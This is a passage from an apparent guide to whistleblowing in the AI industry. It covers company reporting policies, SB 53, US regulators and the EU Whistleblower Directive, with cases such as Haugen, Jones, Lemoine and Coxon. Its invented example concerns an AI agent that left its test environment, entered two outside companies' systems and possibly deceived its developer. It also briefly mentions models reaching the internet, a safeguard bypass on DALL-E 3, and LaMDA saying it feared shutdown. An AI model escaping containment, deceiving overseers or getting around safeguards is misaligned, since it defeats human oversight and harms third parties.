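Nobody has reported whether the two employees also went to the compliance team or the board. Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats later complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. If only the executives responsible for a launch receive a warning, they can leave it out of what they tell everyone else.

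Employees who object to their managers' decisions can also put their jobs at risk. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Her colleagues can't tell which account is true, and that may be enough to discourage some of them from raising concerns.

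### The compliance team and what companies promise

An employee whose manager won't act can go to people who don't report to that manager. A compliance team can open a case, name an investigator and set a date for an answer. How much of this an employee can count on depends on company policy, which most frontier developers don't make public.

OpenAI is the main exception. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). The version dated 12 January 2026 lets employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company report "misconduct" or an "AI safety concern" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith, meaning with a reasonable belief, and tells staff that they may report to outside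 authorities, including Congress and the California Attorney General, without notifying the company first.

OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and considers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that this is the case, or it may refer the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline. AIWI praises the new timelines without noting that they appear only in the misconduct procedure.

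If the tester worked under this policy and reported a safety concern, the compliance team might close the matter after finding that the head of safety had read her memo and made a decision, even if the decision was wrong. But OpenAI treats violations of law, and intentional violations of its own safety policies, as misconduct, so she would do better to start with the false statement in the transparency report. That should lead to a fact-finding investigation and a date.

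Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI found it unclear how the published policy fits with Anthropic's other internal policies, and what legal basis the company has for describing these internal reports as protected. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, are siblings and both sit on the board, so an employee with a complaint about either should find out which other director will see it.

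AIWI found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies, though Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation. Microsoft went slightly further in its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, where it told employees they could use its existing reporting channels for concerns about the framework or AI governance generally. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a non-public policy for xAI employees only.

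| Company | Who may report | Subjects | Recipients | Anonymity and retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors, other service providers | Misconduct; AI safety concerns | Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line; for misconduct, also managers, HR, Legal and Security | Anonymous reports allowed; retaliation forbidden |
| Anthropic | Employees | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; other safety concerns by separate channels | Emergency system, internal forum or anonymous channel | Anonymous reports of policy breaches allowed; retaliation forbidden |
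| Google DeepMind | No AI-specific policy published | Google's general code covers breaches of the code or law | Google's general channels | General code forbids retaliation |
| Microsoft | Employees | Its frontier framework; AI governance | Existing company channels | Anonymity offered; retaliation forbidden |
| Meta | No AI-specific policy published | Meta's general code covers breaches of the code or law | Meta's general channels | General code forbids retaliation |
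| xAI | xAI employees | Not published | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI qualifies its promise to contractors by telling them to report a concern to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A tester at an outside firm might then have to ask her boss to risk upsetting the firm's largest client.

A formal report fails if the person it accuses runs the investigation. The tester's company routes all safety concerns to its legal department, which may well have approved the false transparency report. Even if the department wasn't involved, it works for the company, and AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers have no obligation to pass complaints to the government. Debevoise also tells employers that hiring outside counsel may strengthen their claim that an investigation is privileged, which would mean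 a court could not force them to disclose it. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, but an employee who sent her only written account to the lawyers may have trouble getting it back. The tester avoided this problem by writing to her manager first.

### The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. The process covers the same subjects as reports to the Attorney General, and an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. Protection from retaliation under SB 53 requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard, so an employee who reports honestly but carelessly could be entitled to use the process and still lack the act's protection.

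The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. A frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing at least once a year.

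Anonymity would do little to protect the tester, because her manager and the head of safety know she wrote the memo and would recognise the same facts in an anonymous report. The channel is still useful to her, because the company would break the law if it kept her report from the directors. Anonymity would better protect a colleague who had seen the logs but hadn't yet complained, if enough people had access to the logs and the colleague left out details only she could know.

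A missed monthly update is easy to document, but an update that repeats the previous month's wording is harder to complain about, because the act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. The act also does not require an independent investigator or bar the legal department from taking part.

AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not expressly provide for monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or separate escalation for complaints about senior leaders. The company may do all of this in practice, but an employee can't learn that from the policy. AIWI also suggested that, because OpenAI lets everyone use its anonymous line, it may regard all its staff as covered employees under SB 53. That seems optimistic, because a company can let an accountant use a hotline and still argue in court that she isn't covered, since she isn't responsible for critical safety incidents.

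### How outside assessors score the companies

AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and checked its claims against the Future of Life Institute's data. Legal and governance scholars and a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation contributed to the assessment. It made 13 recommendations, five of them critical. In a preliminary review of the 2026 revision, AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the 13, including three of the critical ones. OpenAI said it had already started the revision when it received the findings. The remaining gaps include the lack of an appeal and uncertainty about whether an employee could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate.

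AIWI's ratings of other companies are much less detailed. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that in 2025, five of the six companies AIWI rated had published no whistleblowing policy. The ratings measure only transparency, so a company with an excellent but unpublished policy would score badly. AIWI doubts that the unpublished policies are any better than OpenAI's. Transformer reports that one unnamed AI company responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

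Companies' wider safety frameworks, which set out how they manage catastrophic risk, have scored low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. For risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

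An employee at one of those companies may find no senior person whose job is to challenge a launch. But Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, and a company may have a capable risk officer who isn't mentioned in its framework. They also acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement.

### Going to the directors

Directors can delay a release, order an outside investigation or dismiss the chief executive. They also risk a lawsuit if they ignore a written warning. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, lets shareholders sue directors who consciously disregard signs of lawbreaking or who make no effort to monitor a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the complaint plausibly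 alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. These suits rarely succeed, but company lawyers know about them.

A letter to a whole committee leaves a better record than a conversation with one friendly director, and the sender can ask the committee to note it in the minutes. Going to the board has failed if the directors simply hand the letter to the executive it concerns, or accept the executive's answer without looking at the evidence.

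**Leopold Aschenbrenner** took a security warning to OpenAI's board in 2023. He was a researcher on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* says his memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and that he feared China could infiltrate the company. He shared the memo with some directors after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

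In a podcast interview summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He said that when OpenAI fired him in 2024, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than given another warning. The main official reason was a leak. He had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, though he said he had first removed anything confidential. OpenAI also said he had not been forthcoming during its investigation.

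The Decoder, citing The Information, reported at the time that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher for allegedly leaking confidential information. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The New York Times that his concerns did not lead to his departure, and that the company had told the board about the hack before he joined. The two accounts conflict on whether the memo led to his dismissal. Both could be right about the leak finding, since a company can have a genuine complaint about an employee and also punish him more harshly because he went to the board.

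No public account shows what the directors did with the memo. According to The Indian Express, staff took security concerns to executives and the board over several years, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. One source told the newspaper that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

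An employee who did the same today would have a better but still uncertain legal position. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish, so a memo about weak security might now report a violation. But the act protects reports to "a person with authority over" the employee. A company could argue that a single director has no such authority, so a letter to the full board would be safer.

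**Ilya Sutskever** had far more influence, as OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, he testified that he had written a 52-page memo about the chief executive, Sam Altman, at the independent directors' request. In it he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to three independent directors in a form that would disappear, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the problem go away. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

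The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and two of the three directors who had received the memo left the board.

OpenAI later hired a law firm to review Altman's dismissal. According to the company's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm also found that the directors had acted without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that concerns about product safety or security had not caused their decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the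 company's safety processes, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Sutskever chose directors who were independent of Altman and willing to act, and they acted quickly. But they lacked evidence which they had checked themselves and could show to employees and investors. His secrecy partly explains this, because directors can't easily test an accusation while hiding it from everyone who knows the facts. An open inquiry, though, would have warned Altman, which Sutskever feared. Toner's account also suggests that a board which depends on the chief executive for information is badly placed to investigate him.

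Aschenbrenner's concern should have been easier to deal with, since the directors could have hired a security firm without accusing anyone of lying. A board is most likely to act well on a warning when it can check the facts without relying on the accused executives and can order something less drastic than their removal. The tester's complaint about the transparency report meets both conditions. An outside engineer could compare the statement with the backup logs in a few days, and the directors could then order a correction. They would find it much harder to settle her argument that the agent's conduct shows a greater catastrophic risk, because they would probably ask the head of safety for advice.

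### Whether to report inside first

The best reason to report inside first is that it can fix the problem without ending anyone's career. A manager can turn on monitoring this week, while an attorney general may need months to understand why it was off. In New York, section 740 usually requires employees to try to tell a supervisor first anyway. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that good internal systems reduce misconduct and catch small problems early. That is probably true, but an employee usually can't tell whether her company has a good system.

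AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't show this, because if nearly everyone reports internally first, nearly all retaliation cases will involve people who did. Comparing the risks would also require knowing how many people faced no retaliation after reporting internally, and how many faced none after reporting externally.

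An internal report can warn the wrong person. A manager who learns of a complaint can delete logs, change the employee's access or agree on a story with colleagues. Reporting inside first makes little sense if the suspect controls the only copy of the evidence.

Delay can be just as serious. OpenAI's internal team noticed by 26 May 2026 that models were reaching the internet, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. If an employee had used SB 53's anonymous channel on 26 May, the company could have sent its first update in late June and told the directors in August, after the attack, without missing a legal deadline. A monthly update is far too slow when a model is already getting out of its test environment.

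Whistleblower awards can also affect whether employees report first to their company or to the government. Debevoise notes that the Justice Department's programme pays only for information the government doesn't already have, which encourages people to go there before their company does. The SEC reduces some of that pressure. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, it treats her information as if it had arrived on the date of her internal report, so she keeps her priority for an award. Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation still doesn't start until she reports to the SEC.

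An insider can write to the board and to a regulator at the same time, as Microsoft engineer Shane Jones did on a single day in 2024, when he wrote to his company's board and a federal regulator. SB 53 does not require an internal report before contacting the Attorney General, and the tester's managers already know what she found, so she loses little by going outside now. She could still write to the directors in the same week, in case they would rather correct the transparency report than defend it.

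## Choosing which United States official to tell

The tester in the invented case is ready to go outside her company, and the officials she could approach have very different powers. California's Attorney General can sue the company over the false sentence in its transparency report. A senator can ask the chief executive about that sentence at a televised hearing but can't fine anyone. She will usually do best with an office that can act on what she can prove, even if a more famous official is willing to talk to her.

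### What each office can do

The table compares eight recipients, and for each of them at least one statute protects some employees who report some concerns.

| Recipient | Can act on | Powers | How to report | Anonymous? | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Deception of investors; contracts that obstruct reports to the SEC | Subpoenas, civil suits, fines | Online portal or paper form | Yes, but whistleblower status then requires a lawyer | Strong, with exceptions for litigation and other agencies |
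| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers | Demands for documents, lawsuits, binding orders | Online form or letter | Yes | Moderate; no programme like the SEC's |
| Justice Department | Crimes, including fraud | Search warrants, grand jury subpoenas, prosecution | FBI tip line or the department's whistleblower programme | Yes for an FBI tip; not for someone collecting an award | Strong at first; a witness may have to testify |
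| California Attorney General | Breaches of SB 53 and other state laws | Subpoenas, lawsuits, civil penalties | Whistleblower hotline or written complaint | Yes | Strong during the initial review |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Collects reports and can pass them to other parts of government; no fines | Incident report | SB 53 makes no promise | Incident reports are exempt from public records law |
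| Other state attorneys general | Deception of consumers; the state's own AI laws | Subpoenas, lawsuits, joint cases with other states | Complaint form or letter | Usually | Varies by state |
| Congressional committees | Any subject in the committee's jurisdiction | Hearings, subpoenas, public reports; no fines | Committee staff | By agreement with staff | Depends on the staff |
| Individual members of Congress | Any subject | Letters, publicity, bills; no subpoenas of their own | The member's office | By agreement with staff | Depends on the office |

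For the tester, the Attorney General is the natural choice, because no other office can seek SB 53's penalties. She could also report the intrusion to the Office of Emergency Services, though it can't punish the company. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, often warns victims of computer intrusions. It could warn the two companies whose systems the agent entered, which don't seem to know about the intrusion.

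The FTC would suit an insider whose company had deceived its customers, for instance by telling parents that a chatbot was safe for children after the company's tests had shown otherwise. The FTC can demand strong remedies. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures.

The SEC has the most developed system for receiving tips, and more AI insiders now have a reason to use it. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anyone who lies to buyers of those shares about the company's models may be breaking securities law. But the SEC has no power to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a tip about a dangerous model has to identify something false or missing in what the company told investors.

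To qualify for an award or extra confidentiality, an insider who files online must state that she is filing as a whistleblower, according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip*. Two colleagues who file together must each submit a tip and name the other. A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous needs a lawyer to complete the form, as the SEC's *Welcome to Tips, Complaints, and Referrals* explains. Even then, the rule on the tip form, which appears in LegalFix's *Form TCR, tip, complaint or referral*, lets the SEC share the information with other federal, state, local and foreign agencies, subject to confidentiality requirements. A guide in the National Law Review warns that the SEC must sometimes reveal a whistleblower's identity to outsiders.

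The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts awards for successful tips at 10% to 30% of the penalties in cases where these exceed $1 million. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) reports that the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people that year, down from $255 million the year before, and that the agency's headcount fell by 17%. Awards usually come years after the tip, so the drop is weak evidence of how the SEC will treat a new one. The loss of staff is more worrying. Debevoise counted only one AI-related fraud case under the SEC's current chairman as of March 2026. It also notes that the time limit for securities fraud cases will outlast the current administration, so a tip filed today could support a case under the next one, though that would be too late for someone who wants to stop a release next month.

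The Justice Department deals with crimes, and most bad decisions about AI safety aren't crimes. Its awards programme covers only certain kinds of crime, such as foreign bribery and fraud in government contracts. Under the programme, a company that reports itself within 120 days of an employee's internal complaint, and meets certain other conditions, can normally expect the department not to prosecute, even if the employee reported to the department first.

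Congress is the best place to report a danger that no agency has power over, because legislators can change the law. Committees can also compel companies to produce documents, but the majority party controls their subpoenas, and a member of the minority can usually only request them. A company may disclose little to a legislator who can't compel it. OpenAI's reply to Representative Casar, for example, left out its employees' warnings.

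Sharing a secret with Congress is also risky. The federal freedom of information law doesn't apply to Congress, so a competitor can't use it to get the file. But no general law makes a member keep a source's name confidential, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in their official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for it. A member who did the same with a developer's trade secrets would have the same immunity, but the insider who supplied them would not.

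City legislators also have some power over AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 after the office of its Speaker, Julie Menin, warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Menin also invited current and former employees of AI companies to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Before accepting such an offer, an employee should ask who in the office will learn her name, and get the answer in writing.

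### How to make contact

The insider needs an independent lawyer, whom she should contact from a personal device and account. *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for AI employees from the AI policy nonprofit Encode, advises them to see a lawyer before making any disclosure that might conflict with a signed agreement. It lists organisations that can help, including the National Whistleblower Center, which refers people to private lawyers, and the Government Accountability Project, which has represented more than 8,000 whistleblowers. Experts checked the guide in July 2025, before SB 53 became law, so its information on California is out of date.

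Many whistleblower lawyers work for a share of any award, which suits a securities case better than a safety concern that offers no award. Someone with such a concern may have to pay a lawyer by the hour or get help from a nonprofit.

**Write a short factual statement.** SEC advice on preparing a tip is to check that the agency has jurisdiction, submit the information as soon as possible, and concentrate on what the sender knows directly. Most of this applies to other offices as well. The tester's lawyer might write:

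> My client works for a frontier developer in California. She saw logs showing that one of its models left its test environment and entered the systems of two outside companies. The company's latest transparency report says that the model stayed inside. Backup logs exist. My client knows of no injuries. She asks your office to have the company preserve the logs, and to compare them with the report.

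The statement omits the argument over whether the agent deceived its developer, because an official would need experts to judge that. It includes the fact that no one was injured, even though this weakens her case, because the company will certainly mention it.

**The first contact is safer without documents.** The office may have no jurisdiction, or the official may have a duty to share anything the insider sends, and she can't take a document back once she has sent it. A lawyer can describe the problem without naming the client or, at first, the company, and can ask who would read the evidence and where the office would keep it. With the SEC, it makes sense to file a written tip early, because Dodd-Frank's protection starts only once the tip is filed. The tip can describe documents without attaching them.

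If the official wants evidence, the lawyer should agree with the official on the smallest set that proves the point, send it to a named person by a secure method, and keep a list of what was sent. The tester hasn't copied the logs and may not need to send any, because an office with subpoena power can get them from the company once it knows they exist.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook's ranking system

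Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on political misinformation at Facebook, went to several officials at once. In 2021 her lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, gave redacted documents to Congress and contacted several state attorneys general. She had also given documents to The Wall Street Journal.

Much of her evidence concerned the software that decides which posts users see. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by how much interaction they were likely to produce. A like earned a post one point, while a substantial comment could earn 30. Facebook said the change would bring friends and family closer. Its own researchers found that the change favoured angry posts, because people argue about them, and that some European political parties had responded by attacking their opponents more.

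Haugen's lawyers argued to the SEC that Facebook had misled investors, comparing its public statements with internal research that seemed to contradict them. When she testified to senators on 5 October 2021, Haugen described the harm to teenagers and to politics, and proposed a specialist regulator with access to the company's data.

Facebook said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives. But her case rested on the company's research, so her seniority mattered much less than if she had offered only her opinion. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it illogical to think that the company would promote angry content for profit, since advertisers don't want to appear beside it. Its head of safety had already told senators that the company would not retaliate against the whistleblower for speaking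 to them.

The SEC is not known to have brought a case based on her complaints. A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram, which Facebook owned, in November 2021, and in October 2023 more than 40 of them sued the company, by then called Meta, over harm to young users. Her testimony to Congress also helped build support for a children's online safety bill, which passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but did not reach a House vote that year. If she had gone only to the SEC, her complaints might have had no visible result.

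### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI insiders asked the SEC to investigate the company. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs* describes their seven-page letter, first reported by The Washington Post, which alleged four violations of SEC rules. All four allegations involved contract terms that could discourage staff from reporting to the government.

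The SEC was a good choice of recipient. It has no authority over dangerous models, but it has a rule against obstructing people who want to contact it, and officials can check whether a contract breaks that rule by reading the contract. The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

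The insiders also shared the letter with Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime supporter of whistleblowers, said that OpenAI's practices appeared to discourage people from speaking up, and in August he wrote to Sam Altman asking for more information. OpenAI told the press that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

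OpenAI had started to change its agreements in May, within days of the first news reports about them and weeks before the letter, so the press and angry staff deserve most of the credit. The SEC has announced no penalty, and Debevoise reports that the agency has since given less priority to enforcing the rule. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

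### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, had no official responsibility for the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, but tested it in his spare time. In December 2023 he told Microsoft that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He deleted the letter after Microsoft's legal department told him to.

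In January 2024, after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, he wrote to both of Washington State's senators, his representative in the House and the state's attorney general. He later met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. On 6 March he wrote to the FTC and to Microsoft's board, and published both letters. He said that Copilot Designer produced violent and sexual images even when users hadn't asked for them. For example, the prompt "car accident" could produce an image of a woman in underwear kneeling beside a wreck. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone. He asked the board for an independent review of how the company handled reports about its AI.

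Microsoft said that it had strong internal channels for such concerns and appreciated employees' efforts to test its products. Microsoft and OpenAI had denied that his earlier technique got past their safety filters. But within days of the March letters, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had named. CNBC, which had first reported the letters, found that the prompt "car accident" still produced violent images. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but said no more, and is not known to have acted.

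Jones had evidence that anyone with the app could reproduce, and he gave the FTC an argument it could use, that an app rated for everyone may mislead parents if it makes sexual images. Microsoft quickly fixed the prompts journalists could test, probably more because of CNBC than the FTC. Nobody has reported that Microsoft carried out the review he had asked its board for. He also took a risk by publishing, since the press was not a protected recipient, but Microsoft is not known to have dismissed him for it.

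### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing whether the conversational language model LaMDA used discriminatory or hateful language when he came to believe that it was sentient. LaMDA had told him that it was a person and feared being switched off. In April 2022 he sent executives a document setting out his case, and they dismissed it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to someone from the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. He also said he had given a senator's office documents as evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology.

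Google placed Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June for breaking its confidentiality policy. Five days later The Washington Post published his story, and he posted an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and much evidence against it. It dismissed him in July, saying that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies. Congress took no known action.

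Hardly anyone doubted that Lemoine was sincere, but most AI researchers who commented thought he was wrong, because a system trained on human writing will produce fluent sentences about fear and selfhood whether or not it has any experiences. The transcript couldn't settle the question, since both sides expected LaMDA to produce such sentences. Lemoine also said he based his view of LaMDA's personhood on his religious beliefs. He was entitled to do so, but a congressional aide had no way to check a view held on that basis.

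Laws that protect people who act on a reasonable belief would probably not have protected him. He might have persuaded a court that someone with his knowledge could reasonably have believed as he did, but no law prohibited a company from owning a sentient program, and the danger he described was mainly to LaMDA. None of the offices in the table had the power to address that danger.

A narrower complaint would have had a better chance. Lemoine wanted Google to develop a proper scientific way to investigate whether its models were sentient, and a legislator could have asked whether Google had one without taking a view on whether LaMDA was sentient. That question has since become more respectable, and Anthropic started a research programme on the possible welfare of AI models in 2025. Lemoine also alleged religious discrimination, which employment law already forbids and civil rights agencies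 investigate. Hardly any of the public discussion dealt with that allegation. An insider with one claim that most experts reject and another that an official can check should report them separately, or leave the first one out.

### Jacob Coxon and public resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after about four months there and three years at OpenAI. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety research, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic would make him complicit in the AI race. He announced his resignation on X, where he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by rushing to build AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

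By going public, he drew responses that a confidential report could not have. Several current Anthropic employees publicly supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, although he also thought Anthropic was trying its best. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that within days two more safety researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google, announced their resignations. By contrast, none of Lemoine's colleagues had said publicly that he was right.

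Legislators responded too. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Four weeks later, Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of Speaker Menin, who has also proposed giving whistleblowers a share of any penalties resulting from their reports.

It is harder to say what changed as a result. Solender found no sign that Republican leaders in the House saw the matter as urgent, and the House had only four more working days before the November election. Some of the measures in the news that week predated Coxon's posts. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) mentions a House bill on independent security audits that dated from July. It also mentions a California law on AI auditors, which the legislature had already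 passed and the governor signed the day after the resignation. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

Coxon gave officials very little to investigate. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he feared future pressure to cut corners. An attorney general can't open a case on that basis, but a legislator deciding whether the industry needs new rules can still use his opinion because he has built these models.

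He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. By resigning, he lost his access to evidence and made it much harder to claim that the company had punished him, since courts treat a resignation as a dismissal only when working conditions have become intolerable. SB 53 would not have protected him for his posts, and he may not have been a "covered employee" because he worked in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. His finances then drew public attention. In November he called his remaining OpenAI shares "blood money" but admitted that he liked having them, and after some ridicule he promised to donate their value to AI safety groups.

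Coxon kept his promise of confidentiality, which leaves Anthropic with little reason to sue him but has limited what he can say. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports that in November he called a chart in the company's presentation to investors an important factor in his decision to leave. He read it as evidence that training efficiency was improving ever faster, but its vertical axis had no numbers, and he said he wished he could discuss the real figures. Anthropic did not comment on the chart, and nobody has independently confirmed where it came from. Coxon hasn't called it false. If he came to believe that it misled investors, he could give the figures to the SEC, because a company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency.

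Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, makes the best case for going public. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that staff who object loudly, and sometimes resign, have had a lot of influence on AI companies for the effort involved, partly because the companies fear losing talented people. He adds that there often won't be time to wait for governments. OpenAI's quick retreat over its departure agreements supports his argument, but reporters could read and quote those contracts. The tester's evidence is in logs that she can't lawfully publish, and if she resigned she would lose access to them and probably her status under SB 53.

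An insider who wants to do both is better off reporting first. The company can then less easily claim that she invented a complaint after leaving, and she can later tell reporters that the Attorney General has her report without describing its contents.

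## Reporting in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Several American frontier developers have offices in Paris or London and sell their models across Europe. An insider in one of those offices has different rights and can turn to different officials than a colleague in San Francisco.

### The Whistleblower Directive

The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so an employee in Paris relies on the French law that implements it. National laws may give whistleblowers more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

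The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, volunteers, the staff of subcontractors and suppliers, former workers, and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. SB 53 leaves out most of these people. The Directive also forbids retaliation against a firm that the whistleblower owns or works for, and it counts the early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation. If a developer in Paris drops an outside testing firm because one of its testers reported a breach, the firm should have a claim of its own, which the American laws mostly do not provide.

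The report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed area, such as product safety or data protection. Conduct that respects the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach. An employee can also report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. When she reports, she needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope.

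She can then report inside the company, go straight to the authority her country has designated, or do both. Governments must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation, but people do not have to do so.

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel and assign an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the employee what it has done or plans to do, and why. A national authority also has seven days to acknowledge a report, and must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Neither the company nor the authority has to finish investigating by its feedback deadline.

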